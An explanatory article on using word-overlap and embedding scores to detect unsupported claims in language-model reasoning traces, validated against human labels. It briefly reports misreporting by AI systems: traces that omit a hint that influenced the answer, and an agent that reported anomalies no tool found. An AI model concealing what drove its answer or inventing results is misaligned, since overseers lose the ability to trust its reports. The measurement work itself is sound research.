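# Lexical and embedding proxies for unsupported claims in language-model reasoning, and how to validate them against human annotation

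## What counts as an unsupported claim, and why proxies are used to find it

Large language models often write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) separates the query (everything the model receives), the trace, and the final answer. The query often includes a source, which is material the model should reason from, such as a report, retrieved documents, a table, or the output of a software tool. A claim is a single statement in the trace that a reader could check against the source.

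Models sometimes make claims that the source gives no basis for. To find such claims in bulk, people often use proxies, which are quick automatic scores that stand in for human judgement. A lexical proxy counts the words, numbers or names that match between the claim and the source. An embedding proxy turns pieces of text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content, and measures the distance between them. Neither measures support directly, so people need to check how often the scores match a careful reader's judgement.

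Take a source of two sentences: "The clinic treated 120 patients in March and 150 in April. Two nurses left in April." A model reasons from it in four steps:

1. The clinic treated 120 patients in March.
2. Patients increased by 25% from March to April.
3. The clinic treated 120 patients in April.
4. A flu outbreak caused the rise.

Step 1 is copied from the source. Step 2 is a derived claim, because its figure isn't in the source but follows from it by arithmetic: 30 extra patients are a quarter of 120. Step 3 conflicts with the source, which gives 150 for April, and step 4 is invented.

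An unsupported claim is one that the source neither contains nor implies. Steps 3 and 4 are both unsupported, and step 3 is also contradicted by the source. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a collection of traces with human labels on every step, uses the same criterion. A step passes if the given documents directly support each claim in it or the claim is a valid deduction from them. Step 2 therefore passes, although most of its words are new.

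*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses finer categories. A sentence is explicitly supported when the document implies it and also contains an equivalent for every event, relation and state in it. A sentence that the document implies without such equivalents is implicitly supported, which is roughly where derived claims belong. The paper divides unsupported sentences into contradictions and fabrications, and adds an intermediate category for sentences that follow only if the reader adds outside knowledge. Its example is a summary crediting the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six wins at the Masters Tournament, written from an article that mentions only his green jackets. Readers who know that Masters winners receive a green jacket will accept the sentence, but others may not.

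The clinic trace could easily contain a claim that depends on outside knowledge, such as "The clinic treated five patients a day in April, on average." This follows from the source only for someone who knows that April has 30 days, so it is unsupported by the strict definition, though most people would accept it. Ding and colleagues put about 9% of summary sentences in this class, averaged over the models they tested. By comparison, about 6% of the sentences written by GPT-5, the strongest of those models, were outright hallucinations. If a labelling team doesn't decide how to treat outside knowledge, its error rate can easily shift by more than the hallucination rate it set out to measure.

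### Support, truth and process

A reasoning step can be supported by the source, true, or an accurate reflection of how the model reached its answer, and it can have one of these properties without the others. The field's vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. Lee and Hockenmaier found "faithfulness" used both for consistency with the query and earlier steps and for an accurate picture of the model's internal reasoning, so two papers that report the faithfulness of traces may have measured unrelated things. "Hallucination" sometimes includes nonsense and sometimes means only content without support in the source.

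Answering the question about process requires experiments on the model. In a test Anthropic published in April 2025, researchers added a hint about the answer to multiple-choice questions, found cases where the hint had influenced the model's choice, and checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time. A trace that omits the hint may still contain only accurate statements from the source. Conversely, if a model did settle on flu as the explanation for the clinic's busy April, step 4 accurately records its reasoning but is still unsupported. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise separates the validity of a trace from its quality as an explanation of the model. A proxy that compares a trace with a source cannot answer the question about process because it has no access to the model's computation.

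Support and truth are harder to keep apart, and here a formal statement helps. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote down a rule for each. They worked on question answering, where a short reference answer supplied with the dataset plays the part of the source. Write S for the source, *a* for the text under test and claims(*a*) for the claims in it. S ⊨ *c* means that S implies claim *c*, S ⊭ *c* that it does not, and ¬*c* is the denial of *c*. Then:

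A text fails on support if it makes at least one claim that its source material does not entail. It fails on truth if it makes a claim that the source material contradicts, or one that is specific and false.

"Specific" covers details such as dates, names and numbers, so a remark does not fail the second rule just for being vague. Under both rules, a text fails if it contains even one bad claim.

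A source S can fail to imply a claim *c* (S ⊭ *c*) without contradicting it (S ⊨ ¬*c*), and most sources don't address most things. Step 3 is unsupported, and the source also contradicts it. Step 4 is unsupported whatever happened at the clinic, but it is false only if flu did not cause the rise, and the two sentences about the clinic don't establish whether it did.

The support and truth rules give different labels when a model adds a true claim that the source does not imply. Suppose the model had written only steps 1 and 2 and then "April has 30 days". The text fails the support rule because the source does not imply the last claim, but it passes the truth rule because nothing in it is false. Anyone who wants to measure truth but labels by the support rule will therefore count every correct addition of this kind as an error. Valjakka and colleagues later found this bias in automatic labels.

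A claim can also be supported but false, because sources contain mistakes. If the clinic's note should have read 130 for April, then step 2 follows correctly from a misprint. As written, the truth rule treats any contradiction of S as a failure, which is sensible when S is a trusted answer key but wrong when S is an ordinary document that contains an error.

In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) judge whether a claim is true separately from whether the source supports it. They gave small language models 76 questions, each with three passages from Wikipedia, and labelled the claims in the answers for both truth and support. For one model, Llama 3B Instruct, 91.0% of the claims were true and 62.6% had no support in the passages, so at least 86% of the unsupported claims were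 true. These figures don't reflect ordinary use, because the prompt asked for equal numbers of claims from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, which makes unsupported claims almost inevitable. Another language model also assigned most of the labels. Still, the results show that a support score can badly mislead someone who treats it as a measure of truth.

Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that false claims matter more than unsupported ones and that detectors should look for false claims. That seems right for a general question-answering system, but it is less convincing where the source is the authority, as with a patient's record or a contract, because a true statement from elsewhere may still not belong in the text. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that support is often the intended target in summarisation and in answering from retrieved documents. Checking for support is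 also more practical, because it requires only the source and the trace, which are already available.

### The cost of checking by hand

The most direct way to find unsupported claims is to have people check every step against the source. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report the time and money spent on a similar task in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Three professional annotators each checked 1,952 claims from language-model answers, taking 294 person-hours in total. Each judgement took about three minutes, so a claim took about nine minutes and cost $7.50 for all three annotators. The average answer contained 11.3 claims and cost about $85 to check. These annotators judged whether claims were true, using up to ten web pages per claim. Checking whether a two-sentence source supports a claim would be much faster, but checking a long source might not be, since Ding and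 colleagues observed that finding the relevant passage takes annotators more time than anything else.

Traces are also much longer than ordinary answers. *Step-Tagging* (2025) reports that a mid-sized reasoning model averaged 95 steps on a set of competition mathematics problems, 187 on graduate-level science questions and 469 on problems from AIME, a harder contest. At three minutes a step, one person would need more than 23 hours to read an average AIME trace. Many steps are only a line long and would take less time, but even at thirty seconds each, reading the trace would take about four hours.

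Difficult material takes longer to annotate. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. The work, including several rounds of review, took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

Checking takes less work when there is an answer key, because a program can compare a model's final number with the known result without reading the trace. Many tasks have no such key. A proof has no short answer to match, and 78.5% of the items in Hard2Verify are open-ended in this way. An analysis of why a clinic was busier in April has no key either. Labels for individual steps are even scarcer. Pham and colleagues built their collection because they knew of no step-level labels for reasoning over a supplied text.

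Even a good answer key covers only the final answer. If the task were to calculate the percentage rise in patient numbers, the clinic trace could end in "25%" and get full marks despite containing a contradicted claim and an invented flu outbreak. In the GRACE test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one bad step still reached the right answer. Pham and colleagues picked those traces because automatic judges disagreed about them, so the share in everyday use may be quite different. There is little doubt that traces with bad steps can reach right answers, though, and Lee and Hockenmaier report the same pattern in mathematics.

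Proxies don't require an answer key or a person to read each step, and counting shared words takes very little compute, even for millions of steps. Researchers still need human labels, but only for a sample, to find out what kinds of mistakes the proxy makes and how often.

### Counting a proxy's mistakes

Suppose someone scores each clinic step by the share of its words that also appear in the source, and flags any step that scores below one half.

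| Step | Words found in the source | Flagged? | Supported? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copied) | 7 of 7 | No | Yes | Correct pass |
| 2 (derived) | 3 of 8 | Yes | Yes | False alarm |
| 3 (contradicted) | 7 of 7 | No | No | Miss |
| 4 (invented) | 1 of 6 | Yes | No | Correct flag |

A false alarm is a supported claim that the proxy flags, and a miss is an unsupported claim that it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, which is one of two in this trace. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the proxy flags, also one of two. Prevalence is the share of all claims that are unsupported, flagged or not, which is two of four here.

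Precision depends heavily on prevalence. In a set of 1,000 claims, 60 might be unsupported, close to the 6% that Ding and colleagues found for GPT-5. If the same rule again flags half of the unsupported claims and half of the supported ones, it catches 30 unsupported claims and raises 470 false alarms. Recall is still 50%, but precision drops from 50% to 6%.

All of these numbers except prevalence change with the cut-off. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't use a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported claim looks more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the clinic trace, pairing each unsupported step (3 and 4) with each supported step (1 and 2) gives four pairs. Step 4 has a lower share of source words than steps 1 and 2, so it scores 1 in both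 pairs. Step 3 scores 0.5 against step 1, because their shares are equal, and 0 against step 2, which has a lower share. The total is 2.5 out of 4, an AUROC of 0.625.

That is better than guessing, but the improvement comes entirely from the invented flu outbreak. No cut-off can detect the contradiction in step 3, because "March" and "April" both appear in the source, so changing one to the other gives the contradicted claim exactly the same score as the copied one.

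## Choosing the source and the unit to be checked

The scores for the clinic trace depend on using only the two-sentence note as the source and checking each step as a single item. Other choices would have changed the scores, sometimes enough to turn a flag into a pass.

### What belongs to the source

The source includes the prompt and any retrieved passages. If the model is an agent, meaning that it calls software tools as it works, the source also includes the tool outputs. It is hard to decide whether to include the model's own earlier steps.

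Suppose the clinic trace had a fifth step, "The flu outbreak caused the April rise," which follows from steps 2 and 4. Only three of its seven words occur in the note, which is below the one-half threshold, so the rule flags it. If we add steps 1 to 4 to the source, all seven words match and the step passes, even though these steps add no new evidence of flu.

Leaving out earlier steps creates the opposite problem. Logically, anything that follows from supported steps also follows from the source, but a checker that sees only the source has to cover the whole chain of inference at once, and that chain gets longer as the trace goes on.

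*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) directly compares three definitions of the source. One of its artificial puzzles starts with the symbol D8 and a list of rules such as VD → H3, which allows a solver to trade VD for H3. The reasoning is correct until claim 7, which uses a rule that isn't on the list. Under each definition, a language model scored how strongly the source implied each claim, from 0 to 1.

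| Claim | Correct? | Rules and starting symbol only | Plus all earlier steps | Plus earlier steps that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: VD → H3 | Yes | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 6: H3 → AZ | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 7: AZ → SG (no such rule) | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8: SG → C6 | No | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With only the rules as its source, the checker rejected claim 5, even though the claim is correct, but accepted claim 6, which is one move further on, so the failure is not consistent. When the source also included all earlier steps, the checker accepted claim 8 because claim 7 had asserted SG.

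The last column comes from a method called ARES, which works through the trace in order. At each step, it uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that the current premises imply the next claim, then adds the claim to the premises with that probability. A claim's score is its average probability over *N* runs with fresh random draws. For a trace of *m* steps, *N* ≥ ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²) runs bring every score within ε of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, ten steps with ε = δ = 0.1 require 265 runs. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so a poor entailment model still gives poor scores.

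On the puzzles, with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, against 0.49 with all earlier steps admitted and 0.62 with none. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the good and bad steps so that the rarer kind counts equally.) On DeltaBench, a set of long natural traces, the corresponding scores were 0.71, 0.70 and 0.59, so ARES had almost no advantage over admitting all earlier steps. You et al. explain that errors spread less in natural traces and that annotators didn't always mark the spread. With a smaller entailment model, Qwen3-4B, leaving out all earlier steps worked best on DeltaBench. Filtering the earlier steps is sounder in principle, but there is little evidence that it helps outside puzzles.

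Another option, which takes less computation, is to check a claim against only the steps it depends on. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes prompting GPT-5 to pick the smallest set of earlier steps, or the question itself, from which a reader could verify the next step. Lee and Hockenmaier report that such selection can reduce computation and make checking more accurate by removing distractions. It also distinguishes errors in a step's inference from errors in its premises.

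In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) study 225 agent runs from industrial maintenance. They count only earlier tool outputs as evidence for a step, not the agent's earlier thoughts, and they also require the step to fit the task's instructions and the agent's assigned role. In one run, an agent had to look for anomalies in a chiller's water flow. The detection tool returned nothing, but a summarising agent reported anomalies. The log stored this invented answer in the same field as the tool outputs, so a script that treated the whole field as the source would have counted it as evidence for any later step.

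### Labels for steps that follow an error

Human labels and the proxy need to use the same definition of the source, or they will disagree for reasons unrelated to the proxy's quality. Existing datasets follow different rules. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark a step incorrect if it was "based in any way on an incorrect past step". *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a set of labelled traces about sound recordings, has a milder rule. A step that only restates an earlier error can still count as correct, but a step that uses the error to reach a conclusion is incorrect and is given the same error type as the original. If a model invents a dog's bark and later picks an answer because of it, both steps count as errors about what the recording contains.

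*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the question by discarding everything after the first incorrect step. In the clinic trace, that would remove the flu outbreak, which comes after the incorrect step 3 but doesn't depend on it. The prevalence of bad steps would also fall from three in five to one in three.

Cutting a trace at the first error suits a different task, finding where the reasoning went wrong. *AgentHallu* (2026) treats the initial error in an agent's run as the primary source of the hallucination. The initial error can be hard to identify. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a faulty step may fit everything before it, and the mistake may become visible only in later steps, so a checker that reads the steps in order tends to flag a later one.

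### Whole trace, step, claim or token

The simplest score for a whole trace is the mean over its steps, but a mean hides isolated errors. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.55, the mean is (9 × 0.95 + 0.55) / 10 = 0.91, the same as if all ten steps scored 0.91. Errors are harder to detect this way in longer traces. *Step-Tagging* found an average of 95 steps per trace for competition mathematics, and in a trace of that length, one step at 0.55 among others at 0.95 leaves a mean of 0.946.

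The lowest step score doesn't have this problem, and neither does the rule that Badave and colleagues use, which flags a run if any step is bad. But both rules magnify false alarms. If a proxy wrongly flags 6% of good steps at random, then 46% of error-free traces with ten steps will contain at least one flag, and so will 99.7% of those with 95 steps.

Means are more useful for ranking traces. You and colleagues paired correct mathematical traces with altered, faulty versions and used step scores to pick the correct one. When the source included all earlier steps, choosing by the mean score was right 79% of the time, while choosing by the last step's score was right only 24% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so many of the last steps' scores presumably tied. The better trace needs only a slightly higher mean to be chosen, without anyone having to identify the faulty step.

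A single step can also combine supported and unsupported claims. "The clinic treated 150 patients in April because of a flu outbreak" shares seven of its twelve words with the note and passes. Splitting it gives "The clinic treated 150 patients in April", which matches on all seven words, and "A flu outbreak caused this", which matches on none of its five. The split exposes the unsupported claim, but "this" now refers to nothing, so a person or program has to rewrite each claim to stand alone.

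Tokens, the words or word fragments that make up a language model's input and output, are usually too small to check, because a false claim such as step 3 of the clinic trace can consist entirely of words from the note. Names, numbers and file paths work better as small units, because an invented one is often an error by itself.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tried this with three models that answered questions about where functions and classes are located in 16 Python repositories. An answer passed only if every identifier, file path and number in it had appeared in some tool output. They compared this rule with an LLM judge prompted to decide whether the tool record supported the whole answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but because both rejected most answers, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect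 agreement, was 0.09.

Elkoussy and Perez interpret this as showing that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer, but their figures suggest otherwise. The rule passed 20.9% of answers and the judge passed 6.4%. Since the two agreed on 77.6% of answers, only about 2.5% passed both, so the rule rejected roughly three in five of the answers that the judge accepted. The rule also passed answers for the wrong reason, because a refusal to answer contains no names or numbers to check.

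### Steps that report and steps that infer

Step 1 of the clinic trace states a fact, and comparing it with the note shows whether it is supported. Step 2 is a calculation, so someone has to do the arithmetic to check it.

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built the REVEAL dataset around this distinction. Three language models (Flan-PaLM, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2) answered questions that required general knowledge, sports knowledge or numerical estimates, and each sentence of an answer counted as a step. Annotators first decided whether a step was relevant. They then labelled it as an attribution step if it introduced knowledge that needs an external source, as a logic step if it inferred something from the question or earlier steps, or as both.

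Jacovi and colleagues split the checking of steps into two tasks, logic and attribution, because they found that the two kinds of thinking interfere with each other. For logic, annotators read the whole answer and judged each inference while taking every stated fact as true. If an answer gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, the inference that Texas has more people is therefore correct, even though the Texas figure is wrong. Logic steps after a faulty inference have no defined label. For attribution, annotators compared a step with one Wikipedia paragraph at a time and chose between full support, partial support, contradiction and no support. They stopped at the first paragraph that fully supported or contradicted the step, or after three paragraphs.

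Five annotators from a pool of 13 labelled each item and wrote a justification for each label. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. This measure corrects for chance, as kappa does, but allows any number of annotators. Jacovi and colleagues moved 224 answers into a separate set, REVEAL-Open, because each had a step on which fewer than three annotators agreed. Disputes about logic often involved a calculation or unit (42%) or a bad inference in a previous step (29%). The main set, REVEAL-Eval, has 1,002 answers to 704 questions. These answers contain 3,360 steps, including 1,979 attribution steps and 1,250 logic steps.

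The models had much more trouble with facts than with inference. The retrieved paragraphs fully supported 43.8% of attribution steps, while 87.5% of logic steps were correct. Some of the gap comes from the choice of source. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. They blame imperfect retrieval for about half of all unsupported steps, but they traced only six of the 21 true ones to irrelevant paragraphs. For another 13, the paragraphs were relevant but the reader needed further knowledge or reasoning, such as knowing which football teams play in Spain's La Liga.

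They also tested automatic verifiers on REVEAL-Eval. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Verifier | Does the paragraph support the fact? | Is the inference correct? | Which type of step is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model | 88.4 | 47.3 | – |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 | 64.1 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 52.3 |
| FacTool (GPT-3 fact-checker) | 71.1 | – | – |
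| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 27.3 |

The T5 model beat much larger models on facts but was nearly useless on logic. About 80% of the logic steps in the test were correct, so calling them all correct would score 44. Distinguishing contradiction from missing information was also harder than judging support, and PaLM-2-L's score fell from 85.9 to 70.7 when it had to make that distinction.

Combining separate verdicts on each step worked better than asking for one verdict on the whole answer. PaLM-2-L scored 76.4 with separate verdicts and 61.9 with one, while GPT-3 scored 71.9 and 35.6. These models are old and current ones should do better, but the test left out the answers that people found hardest to label. The weak scores for step type matter because a verifier that misclassifies a step will apply the wrong check.

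### What a source-matching proxy can measure

Support and logic are only part of what people mean by good reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria for evaluating traces into four groups:

- **Factuality** asks whether facts rest on reliable sources. Its narrower form, groundedness, asks whether they agree with the query, and step 3 of the clinic trace fails it. The wider form includes knowledge from the model's training.
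- **Validity** asks whether a step is free of logical errors. "Patients increased by 30% from March to April" fails, because 30 is the number of extra patients and not the percentage.
- **Coherence** asks whether earlier steps supply what a step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing has explained where 42 came from.
- **Utility** asks whether a step helps to reach the right answer. "Two nurses left in April" is true to the note but doesn't help anyone calculate the rise in patients.

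A proxy that matches text against the source can measure groundedness, but only approximately. The false 30% claim and the correct 25% claim each share three of their eight words with the note, so word overlap does not measure validity. Shuffling the steps of a trace makes it incoherent but does not change any scores. The sentence about the nurses receives the maximum score.

Human or LLM ratings that combine several criteria are poorly suited to validating a proxy for unsupported claims. The "factuality" scale in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) requires every step to be both factually correct and grounded in the problem, and gives three points out of five for "some factual errors or unsupported claims". A low rating could therefore result from factual errors alone, which the proxy should not predict.

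### A decision procedure

1. List the documents, passages and tool outputs that may support a claim, and decide whether common knowledge counts. Remove anything the model wrote itself.
2. Split each step into claims and replace words such as "this" or "it" with what they refer to. Set aside plans and remarks that assert nothing.
3. Mark each claim as a report, an inference or both. Check a sample of these marks by hand if a model assigns them.
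4. Score reports against the source alone.
5. For inferences, find the premises and admit only those that have passed their own checks. Recalculate any arithmetic, and send other inferences to a person or a model that can judge logic.
6. Keep the result for every claim. If a whole trace needs one number, give the count of flagged claims together with the total number of claims.

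## Scoring overlap with the source

With the source fixed and the trace split into claims, the cheapest way to check a claim is to count how many of its words also occur in the source. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Split the claim and the source into words and numbers, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.
2. Drop stop words such as "the", "in" and "by", which occur in almost any text, and keep the rest as content words.
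3. Look for each content word of the claim among the content words of the source.
4. Divide the number of matches by a total.

The total can be the length of the claim, the length of the source, or a mixture. Write C for the set of content words in the claim, S for the set in the source, and |C ∩ S| for the number of words they share. Then:

- Overlap precision = |C ∩ S| / |C|, the share of the claim's words that occur in the source.
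- Overlap recall = |C ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the source's words that occur in the claim.
- Overlap F1 = 2|C ∩ S| / (|C| + |S|), which combines the two.

These measures count words, unlike the precision and recall of a set of flags, which count claims. The clinic note has ten distinct content words (clinic, treated, 120, patients, March, 150, April, two, nurses, left), which gives the following scores.

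| Step | Content words in the note | Content words not in the note | Overlap precision | Overlap recall | Overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copied) | clinic, treated, 120, patients, March | none | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 (derived) | patients, March, April | increased, 25% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 3 (contradicted) | clinic, treated, 120, patients, April | none | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 (invented) | none | flu, outbreak, caused, rise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

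Overlap precision catches the invented flu outbreak. It also penalises the correct percentage, and it gives the contradicted claim full marks.

The earlier count for this trace included stop words and gave 7/7, 3/8, 7/7 and 1/6. Dropping them removes step 4's only match ("the") and raises step 2 from 0.38 to 0.6. With the cut-off still at 0.5, step 2 is no longer a false alarm, though it would be again at a cut-off of 0.7. The order of the four scores hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.625.

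Small text-processing choices can also change a score. A strict matcher treats "increase" and "increased" as different words unless it first reduces both to a common stem, and it doesn't match "120" with "one hundred and twenty". Many stop lists include "not". Applying such a list to "Two nurses had not left in April" leaves only "two", "nurses", "left" and "April", and the sentence gets an overlap precision of 1.0.

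### Why support needs the precision form

A supported claim should contain only information from the source, but it doesn't have to repeat all of it, and most claims repeat very little. Overlap recall penalises a claim for whatever it leaves out, and F1 partly does the same because it combines recall with precision.

The clinic note is too short for this to have much effect. Suppose the source were a report with 200 distinct content words, including the five in step 1. Step 1 would still have an overlap precision of 1.0, but its F1 would be 2 × 5 / (5 + 200) = 0.05. A step with 30 content words, 20 from the report and 10 invented, would have a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 2 × 20 / (30 + 200) = 0.17. F1 would rank this partly invented step above the faithful copy because it is longer.

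ROUGE-L, best known from summarisation research, takes word order into account. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with that of each text. Its F1 form has the same problem with long sources. The precision form avoids that problem but still passes step 3, because "clinic", "treated", "120", "patients" and "April" appear in the note in that order. The correct claim "The clinic treated 150 patients in April" scores only 0.8, because "150" appears in the note only after "patients".

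### K-Precision and human labels

Adlakha and colleagues (2023) ran the main test of these formulas against human judgement in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. They call overlap precision K-Precision, where K stands for the knowledge given to the model. Four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) answered questions from three datasets, each with a Wikipedia passage that should contain the answer. The researchers sampled 50 questions per dataset, for 600 answers in total.

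Four graduate students labelled the answers. For each answer, two of them read the passage and decided whether it supported the answer fully, partially or not at all. A third label settled disagreements. The first two labels matched 86% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, which corrects for chance agreement. The researchers then dropped the answers whose passage was irrelevant to the question, which left 544. Of these, 85.3% had full support, 9% partial support and 5.7% none.

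Adlakha and colleagues compared the automatic scores with the labels using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. They counted only full support as a pass. Correlations are given in hundredths, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Score | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 55.0 |
| K-Precision | 49.8 |
| K-Precision without question words | 43.6 |
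| Q² (generates questions and compares answers) | 28.9 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 23.9 |
| BERTScore, precision form | 23.1 |
| FaithCritic (trained hallucination detector) | 11.3 |
| BERTScore, F1 form | −0.5 |
| K-F1 without question words | −5.5 |
| K-F1 | −10.3 |
| K-Recall | −13.9 |
| BERTScore, recall form | −16.8 |

The direction of the comparison mattered more than the method of matching. BERTScore matches words by vectors instead of spelling, but its three forms rank in the same order as those of plain word overlap. With both methods, higher recall goes with a greater chance of an unsupported claim, probably because longer answers cover more of the passage and also have more room for a mistake, as in the example of the rambling step.

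Removing the question's words from the answer before scoring is meant to stop a model from raising its score by repeating the question, but it lowered the correlation of K-Precision from 49.8 to 43.6. Adlakha and colleagues don't explain the drop, but short answers may be the cause. If the question is "What is the capital of Canada?" and the answer is "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", only "Ottawa" is left to score, so the whole score depends on whether that one word matches.

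K-Precision looks slightly worse than the GPT-4 judge, but the two correlations aren't on the same scale. For a graded score without ties, Spearman's correlation with a yes-or-no label is

ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the prevalence of unsupported answers. Here *p* is 0.147, so even a perfect ranking would reach only 0.61. By this formula, a correlation of 0.498 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.91, and ties between answers would bring it a little lower. A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts could reach a correlation of 1. GPT-4's 0.55 therefore doesn't show that it separated supported from unsupported answers better than word overlap did.

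An AUROC near 0.9 is very good for such a simple count, and the material helps explain it. The passages stated the facts needed to answer the questions, so a good answer could mostly reuse their words. Unsupported answers tended to be short inventions. For example, Flan-T5 answered "1835" when asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils, a date that wasn't in the passage. Partially supported answers were closer to the text. One passage listed a top speed of 22–34 miles per hour and a cruising speed of 9.9 for dragonflies, and GPT-3.5 wrote "around 30" and "about 10-15". Only a few tokens differ, so the count barely changes.

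This early evidence is about models that newer ones have since replaced, and it covers whole answers rather than steps of a trace. Only about 80 of the 544 answers lacked full support. Reasoning traces contain many more derived claims like step 2, which get low overlap scores even when they are correct. The result is therefore a fair guide to steps that report facts from a source, but it provides little evidence about steps that infer something.

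The size of a K-Precision score is also hard to interpret. On the full Natural Questions dataset, Flan-T5 averaged 94.0 and GPT-3.5 averaged 65.5, and Adlakha and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 struggles to stay faithful to its passages. Some of that gap probably reflects style, since Flan-T5's answers exactly matched the short reference answer 41% of the time, against 1.4% for GPT-3.5, which wrote longer answers in its own words. The annotators found full support for 85% of the sampled answers, so a score of 65.5 can't mean that a third of the content was unsupported.

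### Matching numbers, names and identifiers

A common variant ignores ordinary words and looks only for numbers and names. A program extracts each number from the claim, standardizes its format so that "1,200" matches "1200", and searches for it in the source. On the clinic trace, this does worse than counting words. Steps 1 and 3 contain only the number 120, which is in the note, and step 4 contains no number. The only number missing from the note is the correct 25%, so the check flags the derived claim and passes both unsupported ones.

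Exact matching suits tasks where a good answer has to repeat a name as it stands, such as finding a function in a body of code. The rule that Elkoussy and Perez applied to coding agents is overlap precision on names with the cut-off at 1.0, so a single unmatched name fails the whole answer. It works in three stages:

1. Pattern matching extracts file paths, function names and other code identifiers from the answer. A list of about 60 common terms, such as "import" and "json", keeps ordinary programming words out. The formal definition also includes numbers, but the description of the program doesn't list them.
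2. The program collects the paths of all files that the agent opened, along with the names defined in them. A file that the agent saw only in a directory listing doesn't count.
3. Every path in the answer has to match exactly. For identifiers, a match on the beginning of the name is enough.

Elkoussy and Perez used ten questions for each of the 16 repositories. They ran each model on every question twice under a default prompt and twice under a strict one. The strict prompt told the model to answer only from files it had read or say it didn't know. This gave 1,917 usable runs. An answer was correct if it contained the file path and name that a person had recorded for the question. The table gives the percentage of runs in each of the four combinations.

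| Model | Prompt | Passed the rule, correct | Passed the rule, incorrect | Failed the rule, correct | Failed the rule, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Default | 3.4 | 48.4 | 7.5 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1 | 50.6 | 3.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Default | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3 | 3.4 | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Default | 0.0 | 1.6 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
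| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4 | 9.7 | 44.7 | 42.2 |

The two larger models were right about half the time, yet almost none of their correct answers passed. Elkoussy and Perez take this as a sign that the models answered from memory instead of from the files. Some runs fit that explanation. Under the default prompt, answers most often failed because the agent had looked only at directory listings and opened no files.

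The severity of the rule probably explains much of the rest. In one run, Qwen3.5-397B opened the file it went on to name but wrote a long answer with 76 checkable items, of which 53 matched. That answer was wrong, but a correct answer of the same length could easily have failed too. If each item independently has a 97% chance of matching, a 76-item answer passes only 10% of the time. Under the strict prompt, the same model opened about seven more files per run and gave more correct answers, but only 0.3% of its runs were both correct and passed the rule, a result that memory alone doesn't easily explain.

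The results by popularity also fit poorly with the memory explanation. Models should remember the most popular repositories best, but under the default prompt they were correct on 24.0% of runs with those repositories and 52.0% with the least popular. The paper's main text reports this trend backwards. Popular repositories also tend to be larger and harder to search, so the comparison is inconclusive.

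Passing the rule did not guarantee a good answer either. Under the default prompt, nearly half of Qwen3.5-9B's answers passed but were wrong. Often the agent named a file it had opened, but the function was somewhere else. As in step 3 of the clinic trace, every item appears in the source, but the relation between them is wrong. Refusals also pass. Under the strict prompt, they made up 91.7% of the passing runs for Qwen3.5-397B and 71.4% for Gemma-4-31B, so most of the strict prompt's apparent improvement came from refusals.

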